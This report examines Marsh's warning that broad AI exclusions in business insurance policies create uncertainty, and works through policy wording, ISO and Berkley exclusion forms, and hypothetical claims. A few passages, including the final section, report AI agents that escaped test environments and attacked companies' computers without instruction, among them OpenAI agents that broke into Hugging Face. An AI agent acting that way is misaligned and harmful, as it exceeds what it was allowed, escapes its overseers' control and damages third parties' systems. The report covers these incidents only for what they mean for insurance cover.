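# Marsh's warning that broad AI exclusions in business insurance leave firms exposed

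## What Marsh said, and how business insurance works

Businesses buy insurance to cover harm they cause to others and losses of their own. Insurers drafted most current policies before artificial intelligence was common at work, and in 2026 some began adding exclusions for AI-related losses. Marsh, a New York company that arranges insurance for businesses, objects to the broadest exclusions. Its chief executive, John Doyle, and the head of its insurance business, Nick Studer, explained why on 15 October 2026, during a call with investors about the company's third-quarter results.

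The insurer carries the risk and pays the claims. The policyholder is the firm that buys the policy, and a broker such as Marsh arranges the purchase for it. Sellers (2026), in *Marsh looking to cut even more costs*, calls Marsh the largest broker in the world. An exclusion is a provision that removes stated losses from a policy's coverage. A broad AI exclusion applies to any claim with a causal link to AI, whatever the type of harm. It would exclude both a defamation suit over a chatbot's answer and an injury on a building site where somebody planned the day's work with an AI tool.

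### The warning

Doyle said a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Saini (2026) reported the call for the news agency Reuters in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Doyle presented this as an invitation to talk ("We are not trying to poke insurers") and asked for a more nuanced way of assessing the risk. Studer, who has run the brokerage arm, Marsh Risk, since 1 April 2026 (Marsh, 2026), expected uncertainty, contention and gaps in cover.

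Marsh gave its warning after OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked companies' computers without being told to. AI agents are programs that have access to other systems and carry out tasks on their own.

Studer said some AI risks are an "elaboration or an evolution" of a risk that insurers already cover. Others expose flaws in existing insurance products, which gives the industry a chance to adapt them. He was open to the possibility that AI also poses unique risks that insurers have never considered, but he was not certain. He objected to exclusions for the familiar risks, where he said it will be impossible to "unbundle" AI from the chain of causes that leads to a loss.

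National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* gives a hypothetical example from healthcare. An AI scribe, a tool that writes up consultations, puts a false note in a patient's record. The physician misses the error, and the patient dies of a misdiagnosis. Under a malpractice policy with no AI exclusion, this is an ordinary claim about a physician who failed to catch a mistake, and it hardly matters where the mistake came from. If the policy excludes claims connected to AI, the origin of the note may determine whether the insurer pays. Someone then has to work out whether the patient died because of the note, the physician's failure to check it, or both, and how much AI involvement is enough to trigger the exclusion.

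Studer's argument works better against some exclusions than others. If an exclusion removes cover for every claim in which AI played any part, nobody needs to unbundle AI's role from the human one. The parties only need to establish whether AI was involved, which can be hard when software makers build it into ordinary products. Unbundling becomes the main difficulty when an exclusion requires a closer tie between AI and the claim, because the parties must then weigh AI's share in the loss against the human share.

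Doyle also said that there had been very little claim activity so far and that Marsh wanted to understand better how AI risks aggregate. Insurers call it accumulation when many policyholders suffer losses at once from one cause. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) traces the concern to the small number of companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose models other firms build their products on. A fault in one model could affect a large share of an insurer's customers in the same week. The low number of claims suggests that insurers have little reason yet to exclude AI, but it is poor evidence about the risk of accumulation, which is a large part of insurers' case for exclusions.

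### Marsh's earlier statements

Marsh had argued much the same in writing before the call. *Debunking Generative AI myth #3*, an undated Marsh article, rejects the idea that a new technology must need new, standalone policies. Marsh argued that generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, had so far created no new class of risk and had only enlarged old ones, such as privacy breaches, harmful content, copyright infringement and technical error. Banks have used machine learning to detect fraud for more than a decade, and Marsh asked whether a bank that now adds generative AI should lose the benefit of its existing technology policy.

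Marsh asked insurers not to introduce exclusions that remove a policy's core cover merely because generative AI played a part in causing a loss. This is a narrower request than a ban on AI exclusions. Marsh accepted that the shortage of loss data makes pricing hard and that generative AI may eventually need separate treatment. It also listed exclusions that already limit cover for AI losses without mentioning AI: cyber exclusions, which have spread to almost every kind of policy, and exclusions for breaches of privacy statutes and for professional services. Marsh meant the list to show that insurers already have enough tools, but it also shows that policies without an AI exclusion leave out some AI losses.

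Two Marsh brokers, Alessandra Corsi and Rossella Bollini, had forecast the exclusions in June 2024, in an interview for DLA Piper's *The Insurability of AI risk* (2024). They said that most claims they had seen involving generative AI were for frauds in which criminals tricked employees into transferring money. They thought AI would follow the path of cyber risk. Reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) and Lloyd's of London, the specialist insurance market, might start excluding AI from traditional policies, which would open a gap in coverage. The brokers expected AI-specific policies to be ready by then. Studer, however, has since complained in Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* that there is too little insurance capacity for the risks of the AI boom, though he added that this was changing.

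A month after the results call, Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh Risk's cyber practice in the United States and Canada, summarized the position in a Reuters interview: "AI is not a peril." CNA, the Singapore news channel, carried the interview on 17 November 2026. A peril is a cause of loss, such as fire or theft, that an insurer covers or excludes. Schnur thinks AI amplifies risk in all areas. Marsh's clients reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, and she attributed a significant number of them to attackers who use AI.

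These figures are consistent with Doyle's remark about limited claims. An intrusion that AI speeds up is still recorded as an intrusion, so the number of "AI claims" can stay small while AI contributes to more and more ordinary claims. Amplification could still be a problem for insurers, because a familiar loss that happens twice as often costs twice as much, and last year's premium does not allow for the increase.

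### What Marsh stands to gain

Marsh represents the buyers of insurance. Like other brokers, it earns commissions, usually a percentage of the premium, and fees. The company, formerly Marsh McLennan, took its current name in January 2026 after announcing the change the previous October (Marsh McLennan, 2025). Marsh Risk earned $3.7 billion of the company's $7.6 billion revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and Guy Carpenter, which arranges reinsurance, earned $1.2 billion, according to MarketBeat's *Marsh & McLennan Companies Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026). Falling insurance prices were slowing growth at the time.

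Marsh's interests are mixed. A policy with a large gap in coverage is worth less to a client and harder to sell, and a client who discovers the gap after a loss may blame the broker. On the other hand, exclusions create demand for separate AI policies, on which Marsh would also earn commission. The company also profits when clients adopt AI. In August its consulting business, Oliver Wyman (2026), joined Anthropic's network of partner firms, which help companies use Anthropic's Claude models.

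Brokers can be expected to oppose broad exclusions. Stewarts, a British disputes law firm, predicted in *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) that brokers and policyholders would fiercely resist AI exclusions in cyber policies, because such restrictions could destroy the product's commercial value. Marsh's opinion is therefore weak evidence by itself, as an insurer's opinion in favour of exclusions would be.

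### How a policy gives cover and takes it back

An insurance policy begins with a grant of cover, usually in broad terms. General liability policies insure an "occurrence", which roughly means an accident, and policies for directors insure "wrongful acts". National Law Review explains that grants this broad cover new and unforeseen risks unless a specific exclusion removes them.

The policy then lists its exclusions. The standard US general liability form, for example, excludes injury and damage from the policyholder's boats. Some exclusions contain a carve-back, an exception that restores cover for stated claims. The boat exclusion has one for boats ashore on premises the policyholder owns or rents. Insurers can also change any of the policy's terms with an endorsement, a page they attach to the policy. They often add new exclusions this way, and a policyholder who reads only the main form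 will miss them.

How far an exclusion reaches depends heavily on its lead-in wording, which sets how closely a claim must be tied to the excluded subject. An exclusion of claims "for" AI errors is narrower than an exclusion of claims "arising out of" AI, which may apply even when the connection to AI is remote. Bloomberg Government's *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal* therefore advises buyers to seek narrower lead-in wording to avoid denials based on a tangential link to AI.

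In US coverage disputes, the policyholder generally has to show that the loss falls within the policy's grant of coverage, and the insurer has to show that an exclusion applies. Courts read ambiguous provisions against the insurer. This rule matters for Marsh's warning because an AI exclusion with unclear wording may not remove much coverage.

Every policy has a limit, the most that the insurer will pay, and many have sublimits, which are lower maximums for one kind of loss. An insurer that is nervous about AI can set a low sublimit without changing the grant of cover. Many liability policies also impose a duty to defend, which requires the insurer to pay for the defence of a suit that may fall within cover, even if the suit later fails. Lawyers' bills can exceed the damages, so if an exclusion removes that duty, a firm may be badly out of pocket even after winning its case.

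### The four main policies

Most firms of any size hold several policies side by side, and an AI failure may concern any of them.

The general liability policy is the standard US business policy for harm done to others. It covers bodily injury, property damage, and non-physical harms, such as defamation, that insurers call personal and advertising injury. According to Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026), accidents with autonomous vehicles often fit naturally under this policy or product liability insurance, and a suit over a company chatbot's false statement about a competitor might too.

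Errors and omissions (E&O) insurance is for claims that a firm's services or technology failed a client. Malpractice insurance is the equivalent for physicians. E&O policies generally require a wrongful act by the policyholder. Stewarts sees this as a difficulty when an AI agent causes damage by itself, because the claimant must still identify something that the firm operating it did or failed to do.

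A directors and officers (D&O) policy insures against claims over how a company was managed. The usual example is a shareholder lawsuit accusing executives of exaggerating the company's AI capabilities.

A cyber policy covers losses from intrusions and data breaches, and some policies also cover system failures. Typical wording covers unauthorised access to the policyholder's systems, and Stewarts notes that this applies whoever or whatever the intruder is, so a business attacked by a runaway AI agent may well have cover. The business that operated the agent has less protection, because its own cyber policy will not automatically cover an attack on somebody else unless the policy includes system failure and the events fit the definition.

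Insurers write these policies so that one policy's coverage ends roughly where the next begins. In the AI scribe example, the clinic's general liability policy excludes professional services, which leaves the claim to the malpractice policy. If the malpractice insurer has added an AI exclusion, the general liability policy still does not cover the claim. A single endorsement can therefore leave a loss uncovered, even though the firm holds four policies.

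Much of the published guidance on these questions comes from law firms that sell advice on insurance disputes. They have worked closely with the contracts they describe, but they can also win business when companies worry about their cover.

### Who writes the wording

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, drafts much of the general liability wording used in the United States. *The coverage gap*, a newsletter from aicentral, reports that most US commercial insurers use ISO's standard forms. Insurers file the wording they plan to use with state regulators, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. For E&O, D&O and cyber policies, insurers more often write their own forms, and these vary.

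In January 2026 ISO issued its first endorsements that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Insurers may attach them to all, some, or none of their policies. Because the industry relies heavily on ISO forms, Jones Day told policyholders to expect potentially widespread adoption. Common wording also has an advantage for buyers, because a court that interprets a clause shared by hundreds of insurers answers the question for many policies, whereas a ruling on one insurer's private wording may help nobody else.

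### Silent cover and the yearly renewal

Before these endorsements, cover for AI losses mostly existed by default. The insurance industry calls this silent AI cover. The insurer has to pay because the policy's coverage is broad enough to include the loss and the policy does not mention AI. Affirmative AI cover, by contrast, is a policy or endorsement that expressly insures stated AI-related losses. Fenwick, a US law firm, finds that silent cover was most common in cyber policies and in E&O policies for technology companies.

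The term comes from cyber insurance. Companies once claimed for hacking losses under policies written without hackers in mind. Insurers paid some of those claims, then added cyber exclusions across their ordinary policies and sold cyber cover separately. National Law Review sees the same sequence happening much faster with AI. But *Leaders must move from caution to control* (2026), by Willis, a rival of Marsh, describes a split between insurers and brokers that still rely on silent cover and others that have begun to offer affirmative cover while asking stricter questions about how buyers control their AI.

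Marsh's warning does not address the problems with "silent" policies, which neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI risks. In Insurance Business' *Are AI exclusions in D&O becoming inevitable?*, an adviser named Yuen observed that when a policy is silent, people test the limits of its wording until a court decides what it covers. Policyholders cannot be sure they have silent cover until an insurer has paid, and insurers cannot price a risk they never wrote down. An AI exclusion should therefore be compared with an old policy whose cover was already open to dispute.

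Business policies usually run for a year, and an insurer that wants to add an exclusion normally waits until renewal. The policyholder can then accept the new terms, negotiate, or look for another insurer. Bloomberg Government advises firms to negotiate before any loss occurs, asking the insurer to remove the exclusion or, failing that, to agree to clearer definitions and carve-backs that suit the business. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* warns that owners may think they are renewing the same coverage when the insurer has excluded AI, capped AI coverage with a sublimit, or moved it to a separate endorsement. Any one-year policy in force when ISO's endorsements appeared will have come up for renewal by early 2027.

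General liability policies usually cover injury or damage that happens during the policy year, even if the suit comes later. E&O and D&O policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, whenever the mistake occurred. So an AI exclusion added to an E&O policy at renewal can remove cover for work the firm finished two years earlier, when its policy had no such exclusion.

### Three claims inside the warning

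Doyle and Studer's forecast combines three claims that need different kinds of evidence: that broad AI exclusions are unclear, that they will lead to disputes between insurers and policyholders, and that they leave losses uninsured.

Reading the clauses is mostly enough to tell whether they are unclear. An exclusion is unclear if two competent readers with the same facts can disagree about whether the insurer must pay. Definitions are an obvious place to look for unclear wording, since Hunton's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* points out that the market has no standard definition of AI.

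Marsh's claim that the exclusions will lead to disputes is harder to test this early. The direct evidence would be refused claims and lawsuits over the new exclusions, but Doyle says there have been few AI claims of any kind. So the evidence has to come from earlier exclusions, which courts have had decades to interpret. Even a long record of litigation would prove Marsh's point only if exclusions lead to more litigation than policies that don't mention the risk.

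The claim about uninsured losses does not depend on the other two and partly conflicts with them. A clear exclusion can leave a firm with a large uninsured loss and nothing to litigate, while an ambiguous one can lead to years of litigation that end with the insurer paying, because courts read ambiguity in the policyholder's favour. A loss counts as a gap created by an AI exclusion only if the old policy would have covered it, the new exclusion applies to it, and no other policy that the firm holds, or could reasonably have bought, would pay. The first condition will often fail because of the cyber, privacy and professional services exclusions on Marsh's own list.

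## What the exclusion clauses say

Marsh's first claim is that broad AI exclusions are unclear. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who works on insurance disputes, said in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that there was still no leading case on how to interpret them. The best evidence for now is therefore the wording of the exclusions, which is now public for several of them.

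### Five elements

Five elements determine what an AI exclusion removes. The lead-in wording sets how closely a claim must be linked to AI for the exclusion to apply. A definition establishes which software counts as AI. The exclusion may also specify whether it applies only to the policyholder's use of AI or to anyone's. It removes either particular harms, such as bodily injury, or every kind of claim. A carve-back may restore some of the cover.

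ISO's three standard forms, which took effect in January 2026, differ mainly in the harms they exclude from coverage. CG 40 47, the broadest, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI, according to the text printed in the trade publication PropertyCasualty360 (2025). CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, such as defamation (Insurance Services Office, *Exclusion*, 2025).

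The third form, CG 35 08, which the Insurance Services Office also titled *Exclusion* (2025), amends a separate coverage part that some businesses buy for harm from goods they have sold or work they have finished. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, describes it as aimed at the cover a contractor relies on after a job closes. But the ordinary general liability policy has its own cover for such harm, so for a contractor with that policy, CG 40 47 is the form to worry about.

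Berkley, a US insurer, wrote its own "absolute" AI exclusion for D&O, E&O and fiduciary liability policies (fiduciary liability policies insure people who manage employee benefit plans). National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* gives the full text. The exclusion removes cover for any claim "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" the use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity". Rough Notes, an insurance magazine, reported in January 2026 that insurers were considering such exclusions for other types of policy.

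Hamilton, another insurer, has had AI exclusions in its professional liability policies since 2024, according to Insurance Insider's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks*. Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* gives the lead-in wording, which ends with "in any way involving". Haynes Boone's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (2026) quotes a clause with the same lead-in from an actual policy, without naming the insurer. That clause applies only to use of generative AI "by the insured", meaning the policyholder and anyone else the policy insures.

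| Exclusion | Link to AI | What counts as AI | Whose use counts | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47, general liability | "arising out of" | Generative AI | Not stated | Bodily injury, property damage, personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48, general liability | "arising out of" | Generative AI | Not stated | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08, separate products cover | "arising out of" | Generative AI | Not stated | Bodily injury and property damage |
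| Berkley, D&O, E&O and fiduciary | "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" | Any system that infers outputs from inputs | Anybody's | Every kind of claim |
| Hamilton-type wording, professional liability | "based upon, arising out of, or in any way involving" | Generative AI | The policyholder's, in the clause Haynes Boone quotes | Every kind of claim, with defence costs |

Neither Berkley's exclusion nor any of ISO's three forms has a carve-back (an exception that restores coverage), even for trivial uses of AI or for work that a person checked.

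Berkley also listed examples, some of which go well beyond software failures. The exclusion applies to promises a chatbot makes to customers, and to a policyholder's failure to spot AI-made content from others or to train its staff about AI. It also applies to a company's statements about the threat AI poses to its business. Suppose a publisher that uses no AI tells investors it has nothing to fear from AI competitors, then its sales collapse and shareholders sue. Berkley's exclusion leaves little room to argue that the D&O policy would cover that claim.

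Narrower clauses can be harder to interpret. *The Power (and the limits) of AI* (Levine, Schwarcz and colleagues, 2024), a presentation to insurance lawyers, includes one from a policy that covers media offences. It excludes offences "in your advertisement or in content created or posted for any third party", with the condition "that you created using generative artificial intelligence". The condition may apply to both the advertisements and the client work, or only to the client work. If it applies only to the client work, the policyholder has no cover for any of its own advertising, including advertisements that people wrote.

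### Which software counts as AI

Berkley's definition begins with "any machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, infers" how to generate outputs from the input it receives. The outputs can be predictions, recommendations, decisions, text or images. They must be able to influence "physical or virtual environments", but this requirement does little to narrow the definition.

A lot of old software fits the definition. A spam filter uses the words of an email to estimate how likely it is to be junk. A credit-scoring model uses an applicant's income and payment history to predict whether the applicant will repay. Both infer an output from an input, and both have practical effects, because the email disappears from the inbox or the lender refuses the loan. Policyholder Pulse observes that a literal reading could extend the exclusion to matters where companies have used machine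 assistance for years.

The difficult cases involve simpler programs. A warehouse system that reorders bolts whenever fewer than 50 remain follows a rule a programmer set in advance, so it arguably doesn't infer anything. If the supplier updates it to forecast demand from last year's sales, it probably does infer, and the warehouse manager may never notice the change.

Hunton's lawyers, writing in National Law Review, object that the people who have to apply Berkley's definition cannot understand it. Brokers, risk managers, claims staff and judges are not AI engineers who know what goes on inside a particular system. This complaint is fair for the warehouse but seems overstated for most claims, because the definition is so wide that nobody needs to look inside a chatbot or a credit model to see that it qualifies. Technical knowledge matters more under a narrower definition that depends on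 what kind of AI the software contains.

In *People v Burrus*, a Brooklyn criminal case, Chun (2023) considered a defendant's objection to DNA evidence and to a program called the Forensic Statistical Tool. An expert witness testified that the program was AI if the term includes automated systems used to make big decisions about people's lives. Under cross-examination, according to Levine and colleagues, the witness agreed that it fell outside a narrower definition because it used no machine learning, neural networks or decision trees. In a dispute over an AI exclusion, such testimony could support either the insurer or the policyholder.

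Berkley's wording closely resembles California's *Government Code section 11549.64*, which defines AI as an engineered or machine-based system that can "infer from the input it receives" how to generate outputs. Berkley left out the reference to varying levels of autonomy and added a description of synthetic content much like the one California uses only for generative AI. A legislature can use a wide definition because it can limit the resulting duties to particular agencies or uses, but an insurer that puts the same definition into an exclusion applies all of it to every claim.

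ISO's forms have a narrower subject, generative AI, which they define as a "machine-based learning system or model" that is "trained on data" and has "the ability to create content or responses". The forms give text, images, audio, video and code as examples, but the definition isn't limited to these. Verisk, ISO's parent company, based it on definitions from government and the association of state insurance regulators, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by Big I, the trade association of US independent insurance agents. Big I distinguishes generative AI, which creates new content, from ordinary AI, which processes data and makes decisions.

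On that reading, ISO's definition leaves out many of the algorithms that people accuse of bias. A traditional hiring algorithm learns from past applicants and scores each new one, and a lending algorithm estimates the probability of default. Both are trained on data, but most people would not call a score or a probability "content."

An insurer could answer that the score is a "response" to the application, but a court would probably prefer the narrower reading. The forms do not define "response", and Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* explains that courts normally turn to a dictionary or common usage for undefined terms. But almost any output is a response to something, so the insurer's reading would make the word "generative" redundant in the definition.

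The distinction also depends on how a vendor builds its product. Suppose a recruitment agency replaces its scoring algorithm with a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which reads each CV and writes a paragraph about the candidate. The new tool is generative AI, so an exclusion for generative AI would apply to it but not to the old one, even though a rejected applicant could suffer the same discrimination under either. This matters most in professional liability policies such as Hamilton's, since discrimination is not usually a general liability claim. Jones Day places claims about AI hiring tools under employment practices insurance or D&O cover.

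ISO's definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of how the policyholder uses it. A model that can write essays is still generative AI when a shop uses it only to sort complaints into folders. The reference to code extends the exclusion further. If a programmer used an AI assistant to write the software for a garage door and the door closes on someone, the insurer can argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, even though the homeowner would see no AI in the garage.

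Professionals already describe ISO's definition differently. Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, from a law firm with construction clients, suggests that CG 40 47 may be broad enough to bar claims involving "any aspect of AI". Gallagher's *What construction companies should know*, from a broker that competes with Marsh, lists scheduling software and tools that predict hazards among the everyday uses that may cause trouble. Under Big I's distinction, many such tools would fall outside the definition because they predict rather than generate. Both firms are warning clients about what insurers might argue, and warnings tend to be broad. Their readings still give Marsh some support, because both firms work with insurance policies professionally.

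Hamilton's definition, as Policyholder Pulse describes it, covers systems that produce text, imagery, audio or synthetic data in response to user prompts. It names ChatGPT, Bard, Midjourney and DALL-E as examples. These examples help an ordinary reader, but product names date quickly, and Google renamed Bard as Gemini in February 2024. The reference to user prompts may also become outdated, because a program can now start an AI agent on a schedule without anyone typing a request. Other insurers have used open-ended phrases to avoid this problem, and Hunton singles out one that extends to "similar automated decision-making systems". That wording keeps the exclusion up to date but invites disputes about which systems are similar.

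### How close the link must be, and whose AI counts

Suppose an accountant miscalculates a client's tax by hand, then asks a chatbot to write the covering email. Under an exclusion of claims "for" errors by AI, the client's claim is covered, because the accountant made the error herself. Under "arising out of", it is probably covered too. Many US courts require only some causal connection, but the email did not cause the mistake. Under "in any way involving", the insurer has a much better argument for refusing the claim, because the accountant used AI in the job the client is suing over. Haynes Boone finds it easy to imagine claims in which generative AI was involved somewhere in the chain of events.

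Shumaker, a law firm, warns that when an exclusion uses the words "arising out of", AI need not be the only cause of a claim for the exclusion to apply. Matt Levin, a researcher at the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage, told Rosanes that the exclusion could apply even if a contractor used AI for only one estimate, provided that estimate contributed to a later claim. An estimate that had nothing to do with the claim should not trigger the exclusion.

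Some descriptions of the standard form make the required link between an injury and generative AI sound looser than it is. Gallagher says CG 40 47 excludes injury "arising out of, or attributable to" generative AI. The words "or attributable to" are close to Berkley's wording but do not appear in ISO's. Big I advises agents never to assume wording is ISO's until they have checked the form number and edition date.

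Berkley's exclusion and the Hamilton-type clause both apply to "actual or alleged" use of AI. A firm wrongly accused of using AI could therefore lose cover, at least until someone disproves the allegation. ISO's AI forms have no such phrase, although ISO used similar words in two other exclusions it introduced at the same time, for assault and for human trafficking, which PropertyCasualty360 printed alongside the AI forms. Policyholders can use this difference to argue that the AI forms require a real connection to AI.

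The assault exclusion also applies to assaults "committed by anyone", whereas the AI forms do not mention a user. A policyholder could argue that ISO would have used similar words in the AI forms if it had meant them to cover the acts of strangers. An insurer could answer that an assault needs an attacker, while the AI forms exclude injury arising out of a type of system, whoever runs it. The insurer's reading seems to me to fit the grammar better, but courts read ambiguous exclusions in the policyholder's favour.

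### A retailer's wrong instructions

An invented case shows how these differences can affect who pays. A furniture retailer uses an AI tool to write the assembly instructions for a bookcase. The tool leaves out the step of fixing the bookcase to the wall, nobody notices, and the bookcase falls on a customer. She sues and wins $900,000, and the retailer's defence costs $250,000. The retailer has a standard general liability policy with a $1 million limit and no deductible.

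With no AI exclusion, the insurer pays the whole $1.15 million. The total can exceed the limit because the insurer pays the lawyers' bills in addition to the limit. Only judgments, settlements and some medical payments use up the limit, according to an older edition of the standard form posted by Big I (2024).

CG 40 48 does not affect coverage here, because it excludes only personal and advertising injury and the customer suffered bodily injury. If the tool had written a leaflet falsely saying that a rival's bookcases fall over, and the rival had sued, CG 40 48 would have excluded that claim.

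Under CG 40 47, the retailer probably has to pay the damages itself. The tool fits the definition because it learned from data and creates text. The tool mistakenly left out a step, which led to the accident. Bodily injury is one of the harms the form excludes, and no carve-back restores the coverage.

Coverage for defence costs is less certain. Under the standard form, the insurer has no duty to defend a suit that the insurance does not apply to. But the customer may not know that AI wrote the instructions, and her complaint may not mention it, so the insurer may have to pay for the defence until it can show that the exclusion applies. She might also allege that the shelves were too weak, and Policyholder Pulse explains that if any part of a suit is potentially covered, the insurer generally has to defend all of it.

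| Policy | Insurer pays | Retailer pays |
|---|---|---|
| No AI exclusion | $1,150,000 | $0 |
| CG 40 48 | $1,150,000 | $0 |
| CG 40 47, insurer has to defend the suit | $250,000 | $900,000 |
| CG 40 47, insurer owes no defence | $0 | $1,150,000 |

The retailer's other policies are unlikely to help, since D&O and E&O policies commonly exclude bodily injury.

If an employee corrects the spelling in the instructions before they go to print but does not notice that a step is missing, CG 40 47 probably still applies, because the AI's mistake reached the customer. Gallagher gives a similar example in which an AI-assisted drawing contains an error and contributes to a structural failure. The insurer may refuse to pay even though project staff reviewed and approved the drawing.

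But the AI's draft may have included the wall fixing, and the employee may have deleted it to save space. The insurer can then argue that the injury arose out of instructions that AI wrote, while the retailer can argue that it arose out of the deletion. The outcome is uncertain because the lead-in wording, "arising out of", leaves open whether AI must contribute the error or only the document. Hamilton's "in any way involving" would leave less room for dispute but would be worse for the retailer.

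In another version, an employee writes the instructions in English and the AI only translates them into Spanish. Translation software easily fits ISO's definition because developers train it on data and it creates text. Many firms used such software long before they had heard of generative AI, so a manager might honestly tell the insurer that the company uses none. But a court would start with the policy's definition, so the manager's understanding may not help the company much.

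Cause is again the harder question. If the translation left out the instruction to fix the product to the wall, the case resembles the original one. If the employee had already left it out, the translation was accurate and an English-speaking customer would have been in the same danger. In that case the customer read words that AI produced, but the AI didn't add to the risk. Policyholder Pulse reports that courts have found cover where an injury could have happened independently of the excluded conduct, so the retailer would have a reasonable case. The insurer would reply that this customer relied only on the Spanish text.

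Finally, suppose the retailer's supplier wrote the instructions with AI and told nobody. CG 40 47 doesn't require the policyholder to have known about the AI, and Gallagher thinks the form may apply when a vendor or consultant used the AI. The answer is uncertain because ISO's form doesn't specify whose use counts, which is the third element. The retailer can raise the comparison with the assault exclusion.

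The other insurers' wordings are clearer on this point. If a general liability insurer used Berkley's language, use by "any person or entity" would include the supplier, and the retailer would lose. If it used the clause Haynes Boone quotes, only the retailer's own use would count, and the retailer would win unless the policy also insured the supplier.

The insurer also has to prove that the exclusion applies, which means proving that the supplier used AI. This can be hard, because the supplier may be abroad and may have kept no drafts. A retailer could therefore keep its cover under CG 40 47 because nobody can establish whether AI wrote a leaflet.

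These variations only partly support Marsh's claim that the wording is unclear. CG 40 47 is fairly clear when the AI makes a mistake that causes the injury, but unclear when a person makes the error or the AI belongs to somebody else. Berkley's broader wording settles more of these questions, nearly all of them against the policyholder.

### When the policy does not mention AI

Silent AI cover can also be disputed, which Fenwick attributes to the spread of AI. The retailer would have had little trouble claiming, because an injury from bad instructions is an ordinary product claim. Other losses are less straightforward. For example, if an AI agent sends a client's confidential files to the wrong company, the insurer may refuse the claim under an exclusion for cyber incidents, lost data or professional services. Hunton thinks policyholders should currently worry more about these older exclusions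 than about the AI ones, which are easy to spot.

PropertyCasualty360's explanation of ISO's new forms leaves it unclear whether older policies cover injuries from generative AI. It says that the standard policy did not contemplate such injuries and that the new exclusions clarify this intent. But it also says that attaching the exclusions will generally reduce coverage, because the policy had not specifically excluded these injuries before, which implies that there was some coverage to reduce. A policyholder with a claim under an older policy could quote the second statement, and its insurer could quote the first.

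A clearly worded exclusion can settle some questions about cover before a loss. A business that finds CG 40 48 in its policy knows that the policy won't cover it if its chatbot defames a competitor, so it can look for that cover elsewhere or have a person check what the chatbot publishes. Shumaker similarly says that when an exclusion is limited to the output of generative AI, the business can at least identify what is excluded. Levine and colleagues said that insurers and policyholders both want contractual certainty.

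A policy with an AI exclusion still has the older exclusions, however. If the agent that sent the confidential files is not "generative", the AI exclusion does not apply, but the firm still has to argue with its insurer about the exclusions for cyber incidents, data and professional services.

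## Real incidents traced through ordinary policies

Studer's argument against broad exclusions depends on his claim, reported by Saini, that it will be impossible to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. Four cases help test this claim: a break-in by AI agents, a defamation suit, a hypothetical medical error and a dispute over private recordings. They can show how AI and human conduct combine to cause a loss and which policy would pay, but not how often such losses happen, because the public mostly hears about incidents that a company discloses or somebody takes to court.

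### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and said an autonomous AI system had carried it out. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own, according to Mondaq's *When AI Becomes The Hacker*. Hugging Face contained the breach, and Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* says neither this incident nor similar ones at Anthropic and Meta caused any reported damage. Since there is no reported loss to trace, we can only ask who would have had cover if the damage had been serious.

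Hugging Face, as the victim, is in the better position. Stewarts thinks Hugging Face's cyber policy may pay for incident response, data recovery and lost business, and potentially for claims by third parties. A customer that lost business because Hugging Face was offline would need its own cyber policy that covers interruptions at other companies.

Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* expresses more doubt, saying it is far from clear that current wording covers losses from an agent acting autonomously. That doubt seems overstated for the victim, Hugging Face, because the agents had no permission to enter its systems. Alexandra Bretschneider of the brokerage Johnson Kendall Johnson, quoted in Davis's *AI exclusions are creeping into insurance*, has seen some cyber insurers remove the doubt anyway by adding endorsements confirming that they cover attacks by AI.

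An older exclusion, for state-backed attacks, could have caused more trouble. Cyber policies now widely include it, following bulletins from Lloyd's of London in 2022 and 2024. Until OpenAI came forward, nobody at Hugging Face knew who was running the agents, so an insurer could have delayed payment while it investigated whether a foreign government was responsible.

A broad AI exclusion in the victim's policy would change the result only if it applied to AI run by others. Berkley's wording would leave Hugging Face without cover, but an exclusion limited to the policyholder's own AI would not, because OpenAI ran the agents.

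OpenAI's position is more difficult. Its cyber policy would have to cover "system failure", which Stewarts thinks may be hard to establish when an agent acts outside the operator's systems. OpenAI could argue that the failure happened inside its systems, when its test environment failed to contain the agents. The outcome would depend on how the policy defines a system failure.

An E&O claim would need a wrongful act by OpenAI itself. Mondaq suggests there was one, because OpenAI deliberately switched off safety filters for the test and ran the models in an environment that failed to contain them, which begins to look like a lack of reasonable care. But the policy may not apply to an internal test, because it was not a service to a client.

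Outsiders' claims may instead come under the general liability policy. The standard US form covers damage to tangible property and does not count electronic data as tangible, so it is poorly suited to these claims. Insurers also commonly exclude intentional harm. The agents' attack was deliberate in a sense, but nobody at OpenAI intended it, and Stewarts advises policyholders to argue that intent is a human state of mind. If shareholders sued OpenAI's directors for mismanaging the risk, the D&O policy might pay, subject to similar arguments.

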